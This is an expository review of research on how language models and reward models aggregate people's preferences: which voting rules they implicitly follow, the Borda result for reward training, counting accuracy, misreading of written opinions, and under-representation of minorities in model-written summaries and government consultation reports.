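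When users didn't say who should decide, GPT recommended a single option on 93.3% of the conflict profiles, Claude on 97.9% and Qwen on 96.1%. When users kept the decision for themselves, GPT recommended an option once in 1,200 profiles and the other two never did. Almost every response instead explained which approach would lead to which option and asked the user to pick an approach. When users left the decision to the model, all three models always made a recommendation.

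Under the retained condition, when both people had the same favourite, GPT still recommended an option every time, Claude did so 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8%, so the models had not simply become reluctant to answer. When the two people had different favourites but the two rules agreed, the rates fell to 1.0% for GPT, 20.3% for Qwen and 65.3% for Claude. GPT's low rate is defensible, because a third rule might have picked something else. These results suggest that models can detect when the choice of rule matters, but usually don't ask about it unless the user raises it.

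The next table gives the percentage of recommendations on conflict profiles that matched the additive winner. Nearly all the rest matched the least-misery winner.

| Ratings and authority | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, unspecified | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, unspecified | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
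| Film ratings, delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

In the first row, GPT looks almost purely additive, while Claude leans slightly towards least misery. All three models saw the same profiles, and in Du's separate test each applied both rules without error when told which to use. The differences therefore come from how the models behaved when free to choose a rule, not from their ability to do the arithmetic.

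GPT's figure fell by 40 percentage points when the ratings came from films. GPT may have used a different rule for films, but a single rule could also produce such a drop. For example, a model that always maximises the Nash product would choose an option rated 3 and 9 over one rated 4 and 4 (27 against 16), which looks additive. If the first option were rated 1 and 9 instead, the same model would choose the second (16 against 9), which looks like a least-misery rule. Its additive share would depend on how many profiles of each kind the experiment contained. Du's labels record only which of the two winners a choice matched, so they don't show which explanation is right for GPT.

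Delegation also changed the results, but not always in the same direction. For a fair comparison, Du used only the profiles where a model picked one of the two winners in both conditions. With random ratings, the additive share fell by 13.8 percentage points for GPT but rose by 8.5 for Claude and 22.3 for Qwen. With film ratings, it rose by 13.1 points for Claude and 24.9 for Qwen, while GPT's change of 2.5 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

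The delegated prompt also asked for an explanation, so delegation itself may not have caused the change. Having to explain a choice might push a model towards a rule that is easy to describe, such as adding the ratings. That would fit Claude and Qwen, but not GPT's move in the other direction with random ratings. Some of the individual choices would also have changed if Du had just repeated the prompt.

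In the example with options 3 and 4, the models' explanations matched their choices. GPT and Qwen, which picked option 3, described combining the two people's preferences, and Claude, which picked option 4, described maximising the minimum. These explanations help a user who wants to object, even though they don't establish how a model reached its answer.

### When the explanation and the choice differ

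In an earlier, larger study, *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) compared the explanations given by Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 with the models' choices. These models are old and small by current standards, with between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models do now.

The researchers invented 1,500 groups of four people, each of whom had rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. The ratings were random, and the items had no names or descriptions. Each model had to recommend ten items to the group and explain its procedure in terms a beginner could understand.

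Waterschoot and colleagues then compared each list with the top ten under the additive, least misery, most pleasure and approval voting rules. Approval voting counts how many ratings pass a threshold. Their measure gives 1 for a perfect match and puts more weight on the top of the list. With 25 items, Llama scored 0.92 against the additive rule, Phi and Gemma 0.91, and Mistral 0.89. Gemma scored higher against most pleasure, at 0.95. All the scores fell as the number of items grew. Whether a group's members had similar or different tastes usually made little difference.

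The additive rule was the closest match overall, but this is weaker evidence than Du's because the researchers had not selected profiles on which the rules disagreed, and an item with a high total often has a high minimum too. Llama's list scored 0.82 even against least misery, and a random list scored about 0.67 against any of the rules. Phi matched most pleasure and the additive rule equally well with 25 items, as did Gemma with 75.

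The models' explanations often did not match the rules their lists were closest to. With 25 items, 74% of Gemma's explanations mentioned averaging, which gives the same list as adding when everyone has rated everything, but Gemma's lists were closer to the most-pleasure rule. Llama's lists were closest to the additive rule, but only 21% of its explanations mentioned averaging. Instead, 76% appealed to popularity without defining it, for instance by saying that the group liked the items.

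Some explanations also mentioned criteria that the task gave the models little basis for using. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, up from 11% with 25 items. The items were only numbered labels with random ratings, so it is unclear what would make a selection diverse. The share of Llama's explanations that mentioned similarity between users or items also rose, from 26% to 75%.

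Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have combined several procedures, which could partly explain why the lists matched the additive rule less closely as they grew more complex. Or the models may have produced phrases common in writing about recommendations, regardless of how they made their choices. The study cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, an organiser who asked one of these models which rule it had used could easily have recorded the wrong one.

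### Comparisons with people's choices

A model that leans towards the additive rule may not combine preferences as people would. Most of Ambuehl and Bernheim's subjects chose as if they were using a scoring rule, and few as if they were following majority rule. More than 60% gave a middle place more weight than the Borda count does. *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, a later version of the work, describes this as putting more weight on sparing people their least-preferred outcome than on giving them their favourite.

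Moore and colleagues found a similar preference for compromise when people could see numbers. In one of their cases, one proposal saves three groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, while another saves each group $51. The additive rule picks the first because it has the higher total, and the Nash product picks the second because it has the higher product. Across cases where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash product's winner in 116 of 216 responses and the additive winner in 37. The counts were 165 and 26 with a chart whose areas represented the totals, although such a chart might have been expected to help the additive rule.

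Studies of how models divide resources, a related task, do not point to one implicit rule either. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that most models put efficiency first, even when the result was very unequal. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to choose divisions in which nobody would rather have another person's share. When this conflicted with making everyone equally well off, models rarely chose equality, whereas people tend to prefer less inequality. The models tested are now at least a year old, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model that adds up film ratings will treat every conflict that way.

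One response is to use a model to choose between named rules. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained two small models on 890 of 1,152 people's assessments of group recommendations. For each new group, their system computes what each of six rules would recommend. A trained model then predicts how fair, satisfying or agreeable people would find each result, and the system uses the rule with the best prediction. In a study with 284 participants, the system's recommendations had the highest average score for group consensus. The choice of rule still depends on a model's prediction, but the organiser can record which rule produced each recommendation and check the calculation.

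### A rule that follows from the training method

For the models above, researchers had to guess the rule from the outputs. In the Borda result for reward models, from *Distributional Preference Learning*, they can instead derive the rule from the training method.

The reward model gives each option *a* a score, *r(a)*. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that a person will prefer the first option:

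*P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>)*

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At the best fit, no small change to any score would help, which means that each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate.

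Return to the original fifteen people, six of whom rank the norms A, B, C, five C, B, A and four B, C, A. Suppose that everyone compares every pair. Each norm then takes part in 30 comparisons:

| Norm | Wins | Win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (answer fully) | 6 against B + 6 against C = 12 | 12/30 | 0 |
| B (answer with cautions) | 9 against A + 10 against C = 19 | 19/30 | 0.64 |
| C (refuse) | 9 against A + 5 against B = 14 | 14/30 | 0.18 |

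Only differences between scores matter, so A's score can be set at 0. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 65% of the time and C 61% of the time, when the true figures are 60% and 67%. But B's average win rate is 63% in both cases, and the averages for A and C match too.

The last step is to show that a higher win rate always means a higher score. If we add an imaginary contest between each option and itself, counted as half a win, every option's total rises by the same amount. The order therefore stays the same, and all options now face the same opponents. An option with a higher score then has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. The wins in the table are the norms' Borda points, so the reward model ranks B first, then C, then A.

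The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of options drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any score but has no information about who made each comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a shorter version of the same result and writes the Borda count as the sum of an option's win probabilities against all the others.

The Borda count differs from the additive rule because it uses comparisons, which record which option someone prefers but not by how much. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are from richer families and would slightly rather not read about grants for poorer students, while the poorer users need that information badly. Adding up the benefits would favour including the grant information, but the Borda count favours leaving it out. The paper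 also proves that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit.

The theorem does not predict what the finished chatbot will do when an organiser gives it fifteen new opinions. In Du's example, option 4 is the Borda winner, yet GPT and Qwen chose option 3. The reward model is only one influence even on the chatbot's ordinary answers. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but an answer that the original model almost never gave can still be rare.

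### How the data can change the derived rule

The result predates language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the result's central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also show that the ranking depends on which answers people are asked to compare, because an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating another answer drawn at random.

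Suppose that in a different group of fifteen people, nine rank the norms A, B, C and six rank them B, C, A. Norm A beats both B and C by nine votes to six, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count by 21 points to 18, because all fifteen people rank it above C. An and Du list this kind of result among the failures that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

Suppose developers collect comparisons by drawing answers at random from a model. B scores higher than A if refusals make up more than a fifth of those answers, because B always beats refusals, and A scores higher if they make up less. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and everyone still prefers B to C.

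The share of refusals in such a sample may be an accident, because a language model can paraphrase the same refusal many times. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Someone must decide how to measure similarity, much as someone had to decide which criteria expressed the same idea when merging them in CoVal.

How developers process the labels can also change the rule. Some collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another result, that the standard method respects majorities and picks the Condorcet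 winner if each comparison has a single labeller. This result and the Borda theorem rest on different assumptions about the data, so both can be true. A developer would need to know how the labels were collected to tell which applies.

Real reward models also cannot set each answer's score independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues prove that this can break even the Pareto condition: the reward model can rank an answer above one that everybody preferred, which the Borda count would never do. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training looks for one set of weights that fits all the comparisons together, and those weights may misrank a pair on which everybody agrees in order to fit the rest better.

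## Can a model be relied on to carry out a rule it has been given?

An organiser who doesn't want a model to choose the rule can name one in the prompt. The result depends on whether the model applies that rule correctly. If participants have submitted ratings or rankings, the model only has to count them. If they have written paragraphs, it must first work out what each person prefers, and if it gets that wrong, it will apply the rule to the wrong preferences.

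### Counting ratings

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested language models' counting on 1,000 invented groups. Each group had two, four or eight people, with random ratings from 0 to 10 for 5, 10, 25 or 50 items. For each group, the researchers picked the additive, least-misery, most-pleasure or approval voting rule, explained it in the prompt and asked for the winning item. They checked the answers against the results from ordinary code.

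The four models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, the largest, gave a correct answer for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 for 56% each. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, such as ten items rated by eight people. All four models did worse with 100 or more ratings. Phi-4 was right on 57% of the groups with 50 items, which had 100, 200 or 400 ratings.

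Even these figures are generous, because an answer counted as correct if it included any item tied for first place. Ties were common under the most-pleasure rule. With eight people and 50 items, about half the items would have at least one top rating, so a random pick would often be right. The models scored 82% on that rule, compared with 69% on approval voting, 62% on the additive rule and 58% on least misery. Mistral also tended to list too many items, which probably raised its score.

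The layout of the ratings made a large difference. The next table gives Phi-4's accuracy on the groups with 50 items.

| Number of ratings | Grouped by item | Grouped by person | Plain table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

Grouping by item may have worked best because it puts the numbers the model has to add or compare next to each other. But submissions arrive one person at a time, so an organiser who pastes them into a prompt as they come in will be using the layout that did worst on the larger groups.

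Worked examples helped more than any other change to the prompt. When Waterschoot and colleagues included three example groups with their correct answers, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 57% to 85%. It was above 90% with 100 or 200 ratings but fell to 71% with 400. Asking for an explanation, or replacing the item numbers with film titles, made no significant difference.

Current models do much better on small profiles. Du's main experiment left the choice of rule open, but in a separate test the prompt named the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each applied both the additive and least-misery rules to 250 profiles, and all 1,500 answers were correct. If the trials were independent, the error rate on such profiles is probably below about 0.2%.

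But each of those profiles had only two people and five options, or ten ratings in all. Phi-4 was already nearly perfect at that size, the smallest in the earlier study. Du's test therefore doesn't show how current models would do with 400 ratings, let alone several thousand. The earlier study doesn't show this either, because a decline that starts at 100 ratings in a small model from 2024 could start much later in a current one, or not matter in practice. Both studies also left out rules with several rounds, such as instant runoff.

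### Larger groups and longer procedures

Some evidence on larger groups comes from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026), which gave models released in 2025 complete rankings and asked how many people preferred one option to another. This count decides every head-to-head contest. With 50 people ranking 50 options, GPT-5.2 was always right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%. With 100 people ranking 100 options, the figures fell to 40%, 57% and 13%. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, but the declines are large.

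Most errors were small. When GPT-5.2 was wrong about the larger profiles, it was off by about three people on average. An error of that size could reverse a result of 51 to 49, but not one of 60 to 40. Some rules also need many counts. Comparing every pair of 16 draft statements, the number in the forerunner of the Habermas Machine, takes 120. A model that got each count right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 120 right only about 30% of the time. Many of the mistakes would not change the winner, but the organiser would have to redo the count to find out.

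Hosseini and colleagues also tested models on matching problems, which provide the nearest evidence on procedures with several rounds. In one, the model must pair up members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The standard method works through rounds of proposals, and an early mistake can affect every later round. Accuracy fell quickly as the groups grew, even when a solution always existed. Instant runoff is simpler, so models might do better on it.

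*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes instant runoff. A model plays one of five voters and knows how the other four have voted. It must decide whether an insincere ballot would get it a better result under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff or a head-to-head rule. To answer well, it has to work out who would win with each ballot it could cast. The paper reports the design and some baseline scores, but no results from language models. In one baseline, a random valid ballot improves the voter's result in 30% of the instant-runoff elections where an improvement is possible, and in 13% of the Borda ones. Results from models would give some evidence of how well they understand multi-round rules, though only for very small electorates.

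### Reading preferences before counting them

A model that tallies views written in prose can get the total wrong by misreading the texts or by miscounting them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) separated these two sources of error. It gave models long collections of short texts, such as reviews and messages, and asked questions that required sorting the texts into categories and counting them. Most models scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. The researchers then labeled each text with its correct category, so the models only had to find and count the relevant ones. The four models tested this way scored 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points higher, so misreading explained only a small part of the problem.

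Some of the scores were low because models left questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. For an organiser, no answer is better than a wrong total that looks right.

A model is likely to have more trouble reading opinions about norms than the texts Bertsch and colleagues used. They chose texts that were easy to classify and removed the ones that two other models both got wrong. A participant in the medicine example might write, "I suppose it should tell people, but I'd hate my teenage son to get that answer." That could be read as support for full answers, answers with cautions, or refusals for some users.

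A single misreading can change the outcome. In the original group of fifteen, five people rank the norms C, B, A (refuse, answer with cautions, answer fully). Suppose the model reads one of their submissions as B, C, A, perhaps because most of it discusses cautions.

| Rule | Correct ballots | One ballot misread |
|---|---|---|
| First choices (A, B, C) | 6, 4, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Instant runoff | C beats A by 9 to 6 | B beats A by 9 to 6 |
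| Borda points (A, B, C) | 12, 19, 14 | 12, 20, 13 |
| Borda winner | B | B |

Instant runoff now eliminates C instead of B, so the assistant answers with cautions when the correct count would have made it refuse. A model that read every submission correctly but miscounted the first choices this way would make the same mistake. The Borda winner doesn't change, because B leads by five points and swapping two neighbouring norms on one ballot changes the gap between them by only two. C would win only after three such errors against B.

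With more participants, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. The models in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* were right 65% to 77% of the time when they predicted which of two proposals from the same candidate's programme a person would choose. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, whichever option a person prefers. If 60% of a large group prefers caution to refusal, the model will record about 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), which is still a majority.

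Suppose instead that 45% of participants prefer caution and the model reads all of them correctly, but it misreads a fifth of those who prefer refusal as preferring caution. It would then record 56% in favour of caution (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2). The model is right about 89% of the participants, much more often than in the first case, but it reports the wrong majority. Adding more participants would make the wrong result look more certain.

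### What happens when a model only does the reading

*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, November 2026) tested a system in which models read opinions and ordinary arithmetic combined them. The study used 474 reviews of four London restaurants and 600 reviews of twelve in Madrid. Small models that can run on one graphics card labelled each review ten times on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The system converted the labels to numbers and averaged them for each restaurant.

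The reviewers had also given star ratings, which the models did not see. In London, the correlation between the models' scores and the stars was between 0.75 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, every model scored the reviews lower than the reviewers had, by 0.05 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Scoring every restaurant too low by the same amount would not change their order, but underrating only people who express approval mildly would put the restaurants they like at a disadvantage.

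The Ivy ranked first in London by star rating, while four of the five small models ranked J. Sheekey first. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because The Ivy led by only 0.01 points and the stars rate the visit, not the text of the review. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also calculated which restaurants could plausibly be the best, given the limited number of reviewers. Neither the star ratings nor any model's scores identified a single winner in either city.

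They also compared two sources of instability. When they redrew the model's answers at random from the ten it had given for each review, the London winner stayed the same 86% to 100% of the time. When they redrew the reviewers, so that some counted more than once and others not at all, it stayed the same only 47% to 71% of the time. If an organiser runs a model ten times and always gets the same winner, the model is consistent, but a different sample from the same public could still have chosen another winner.

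Rounding caused a further loss. Every London restaurant had an average in the "positive" range, so their order depended entirely on the decimals. When the researchers rounded to the nearest label at every stage, at most two scores remained, and most restaurants were tied. An organiser who asks a model to sort opinions into a few categories should therefore keep the averages unrounded until the end.

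### Can a fairer rule make up for bad ballots?

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) found that some rules give similar results even when many ballots are wrong. They gave older models descriptions of real voters, including their demographics, political interests and priorities, and asked the models to vote as those people would. One of the elections was a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget.

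The models' ballots matched the voters' real ballots poorly. The average match was 5.7% in the actual Aarau vote and 28% in a simpler survey version, compared with 84.5% in US national elections, where the models had only two choices. The collective results matched much better, especially under rules designed for proportional representation.

One of these rules, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, to be spent only on projects that voter supports. If 100 voters share 10,000 francs, 30 of them can fund a project that costs 3,000. The usual alternative, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the match between the results from AI-cast ballots and the real results averaged 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy.

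Equal shares had an advantage partly because it funds more projects, which makes a match more likely. When Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%. They attribute the rest to cheap projects, which need few supporters and so tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same even when 80% of the voters abstained.

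That stability is useful, but it also makes a good match weak evidence that the ballots were accurate. If removing most of the voters hardly changes the winners, replacing many ballots with wrong ones may hardly change them either. The benefit may also be smaller for AI norms, which don't have prices, so no norm can win just because it is cheap. The models in this study guessed votes from personal profiles. Models that read what people have written about the question itself should make fewer and different errors.

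### Letting ordinary code count

The obvious remedy is to have the model turn each submission into a ballot and let ordinary code apply the rule. Several studies suggest that this kind of division works. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model picked out the relevant records from a long text and a separate program tallied them. On 174 matched tasks, a Qwen model scored 63 percentage points higher this way than by reading the text directly, and a Gemma model scored 56 points higher.

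A model can also organise the work itself. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that lets a model write code, split a long input and call further models on the parts. This system consistently beat GPT-5 alone on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a related system that gives the parts to full agents instead, which raised GPT-5's score on the Oolong benchmark from 59% to 81%.

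An explicit voting rule can choose better than a model, even when the model is given voters' complete rankings. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gave GPT 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings of them, but a voting rule picked better statements by the paper's measure of common ground.

But code can only count the ballots it receives, and people often leave part of their ranking unstated. Hosseini and colleagues found that models tend to fill these gaps without saying so. Some added the missing options in alphabetical order, and others assumed that a person who had ranked only one of two options preferred that one. When the models could write and run code, they stopped making errors caused by the size of the profile. But every answer to the two kinds of unanswerable question the researchers describe was still wrong, because the models had written their assumptions into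 the program.

In the medicine example, the five people who want refusals might write only that the assistant should never discuss doses. If the program adds the other norms in alphabetical order, their ballots become C, A, B instead of C, B, A. A then has 17 Borda points, while B and C have 14 each, so the assistant answers fully. There is also no longer a head-to-head winner, because A now beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Instant runoff still chooses C. This time the Borda count changes its result, even though the code runs correctly.

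An organiser could send each extracted ballot back to its author before the count, which would catch many misreadings and let people fill in what they had left out. This would help less with someone who wants full answers for adults and refusals for children, because that view doesn't fit A, B or C. Somebody chose those three options before the model read anything, and code cannot count support for an option that isn't listed.

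## Whose opinions go missing when a model condenses hundreds into one text?

A written summary isn't limited to a preset list of options, so a model can report a view the organiser never thought of. But one page can't hold 300 opinions, so the model has to choose which views to keep and how much weight to give each. This makes summarising a form of aggregation. A view the model leaves out has no effect on anyone who reads only the summary.

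### Three standards for a summary

Suppose 300 people write about how an AI should respond to questions about medicine doses. 180 want answers with cautions, 90 want refusals and 30 want full answers. A model has to report their views in ten sentences, and it could aim for any of three standards.

| Standard | Cautions (180 people) | Refusals (90 people) | Full answers (30 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
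| Majority view | 10 sentences | None | None |
| Coverage of every view | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Space in proportion to support | 6 | 3 | 1 |

An organiser who needs a single instruction for an assistant may want only the majority view. Someone still deciding needs to hear every serious objection, and someone who wants to know how opinion divides needs the proportions. The proportional text in this example also covers every view, but that is not always possible. If three of the 300 people wanted the assistant to refer users to a pharmacist, their proportional share of the text would be a tenth of a sentence.

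*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes a stricter kind of coverage, equal representation, which gives each group the same number of passages however many members it has. When there are only two sides, a formula from *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026) can express all of these standards:

*q̂ / (1 − q̂) = [q / (1 − q)]<sup>a</sup>*

Here *q* is the share of people on one side, and *q̂* is the share that the summary gives them. The paper uses values of *a* above 1 to represent summaries that exaggerate majorities. When *a* = 2, for example, a majority of two to one appears as four to one. Setting *a* to 1 gives each side space in proportion to its share, and setting it to 0 gives both sides equal space. As *a* grows without limit, the minority's share of the summary approaches zero.

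Whether one method outperforms another can depend on the standard used to judge them. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A summary based only on the satisfied reviews could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. The paper compares a system that selects reviews in proportion to how common each opinion is with one that selects varied reviews. The proportional system did better by 8 percentage points when a panel of models judged whether answers reflected how common each view was, but the two did about equally well when the panel judged only whether answers mentioned every perspective.

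Giving each group space in proportion to its size also doesn't account for repetition, as *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) points out. If all 180 people who want cautions give the same reason, one sentence may be enough, while the 30 who want full answers may have ten different reasons. The paper instead proposes checking whether the summary is equally likely to cover the content of each group's documents.

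### What DeliberationBank measured

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing summaries. It covers ten questions, of which five have two sides, such as whether US tariffs would do good or harm, and five are open, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

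Five models then wrote 750 summaries. Their instructions were to write "an overall summary", with no standard specified. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented that opinion. They also rated how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers the summary was, and compared it with a second one.

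To test more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. Across the four qualities, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. But the researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets, so many of the test summaries had probably also appeared in training with other people's ratings. On two new questions, DeliberationJudge's correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

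In the main test, 18 models summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and the judge scored each summary from 0 to 1 against every opinion in its set. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Newer models have since replaced most of the leading models.

Scores rose as the sets grew to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets, but repetition among the opinions could produce the same pattern. A view that 3% of people hold has a 26% chance of appearing among ten random opinions and a 95% chance among 100. Beyond 100, most new opinions repeat something already in the set, and a short summary has little room for the exceptions. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar number for human analysts, whom the department's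 guidance advises to draw up a list of themes from 100 to 200 responses.

An average score is also a poor measure of how well a summary represents small groups. If a summary scored 0.1 lower for 3% of participants, the average would fall by only 0.003.

### Two kinds of minority

The researchers therefore looked at minorities separately. They put each of the questions about tariffs and AI to 1,000 new participants, and asked them whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. The models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question. With every model, the people who had answered "yes" received lower representativeness scores than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI.

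The second test did not use what people thought of their own position. Software converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then flagged the opinions that were least like their neighbours. These also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Repeating the test on all ten original questions gave an average gap of 0.036. Random groups of the same size differed from the other participants by only about 0.001, so the size of the minority groups does not explain the gap.

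The two tests identified mostly different people. On each question, fewer than 10% of the people identified by at least one test were identified by both. For the tariffs question, the published figures imply that each test identified about 110 people and that 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

This makes sense because the tests measure different things. Participants guessed what other people thought without seeing their answers. One person who felt in the minority wrote that it was unclear whether tariffs would help and that more data was needed, and many others wrote something similar. The software flagged someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha and had no reason to feel at odds with the country. On tariffs, it searched for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and undecided people, so it could flag a supporter with an odd argument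 but not an opponent with a typical one, even if opponents were rare.

Neither test isolates the voting minority, the people on the smaller side of a question. The Habermas Machine study did measure their influence, though in much smaller groups, and found that the first statements gave minority positions roughly proportional weight.

### How much do these gaps matter?

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites DeliberationBank as showing that summaries systematically under-represent minorities. The pattern holds across models, but the size of the gaps is harder to interpret. The judge's 0-to-1 scale corresponds to eight points on the scale people used, because the researchers stretched it to fit the comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.64 of a point on the original five-point ratings, which is substantial. The average gap of 0.036 is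 about 0.3 of a point, and the gap of 0.02 is less than 0.2. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score.

A proportional summary should also produce some gap. In the medicine example, people whose view gets one sentence will usually find the text less representative of them than people whose view gets six. We would expect no gap only if every view got equal coverage. The random groups don't help with this, because they contain mostly common opinions. To find out whether models fall short of proportionality, researchers would need to measure the gap in summaries already known to be proportional, and DeliberationBank has no such baseline.

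*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes an older, non-LLM method that clearly failed to represent topics proportionally when it picked ten statements to summarise a public discussion. Infrastructure and transit accounted for 21% of the original statements, so a proportional summary would have included about two on that topic, but this one included none. It included five on urban planning and the environment, which accounted for 16%.

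What a summary omits matters as well as how much it omits. A policymaker loses little if a summary leaves out the mention of kombucha. The software also flagged an opinion that supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. A summary without that opinion could still report support for tariffs accurately, but it would omit one of the reasons for that support.

The judge adds further uncertainty, because its errors may not be random. The software picked out opinions because they were unusual, and a judge trained on a few thousand ratings may score unusual opinions low whatever the summary contains. That would exaggerate the gap. But a weak predictor also tends to score everyone near the average, which would make a real gap look smaller. The researchers could have reduced this uncertainty by asking the self-described minority participants to rate the summaries.

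### Summaries of government consultations

Governments already use models for this work. In October 2025, a public consultation on AI policy by Canada's innovation department (ISED) drew more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants. Four language models sorted the answers into themes, and staff reviewed the results. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) took some of its text directly from the models' output.

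The official summary reports "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and strong governance. It also says that people were divided between optimism and scepticism about AI, but doesn't say how many were on each side. The technology news site BetaKit searched the answers for keywords and found that 35.6% mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms (*We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*). These figures give some idea of the balance, but they are crude, since one answer can mention both and a person who writes "privacy" may not be worried about it.

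The same consultation included 32 reports from an expert task force. The law professor Michael Geist compared them with the government's account, partly by using chatbots to summarise the reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) writes that some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian companies. The official summary presented trust as an agreed goal and left out most of this dispute. Because officials also worked on the text, the comparison can't show whether they or the models removed the disagreement.

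Publishing the number of people behind each view would help, but the Department for Transport advises its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, because consultation respondents choose to take part and don't represent the public. It also warns that a common theme is not necessarily more important for policy than a rare one. An organiser could address both concerns by publishing the counts and stating that they describe the submissions, not the population.

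A rare comment can be influential. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on proposed US federal rules. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified, the agency adopted some of the comment's wording about 11% of the time.

The British department's tool therefore looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that may matter for policy. This applies the coverage standard to selected rare views, while a separate count gives the proportions. In a blind test, the tool found 124 (75%) of the 165 main themes that human analysts had found. The figure ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. Half of the tool's themes had no match on the analysts' lists, but some may have been real themes that the analysts missed.

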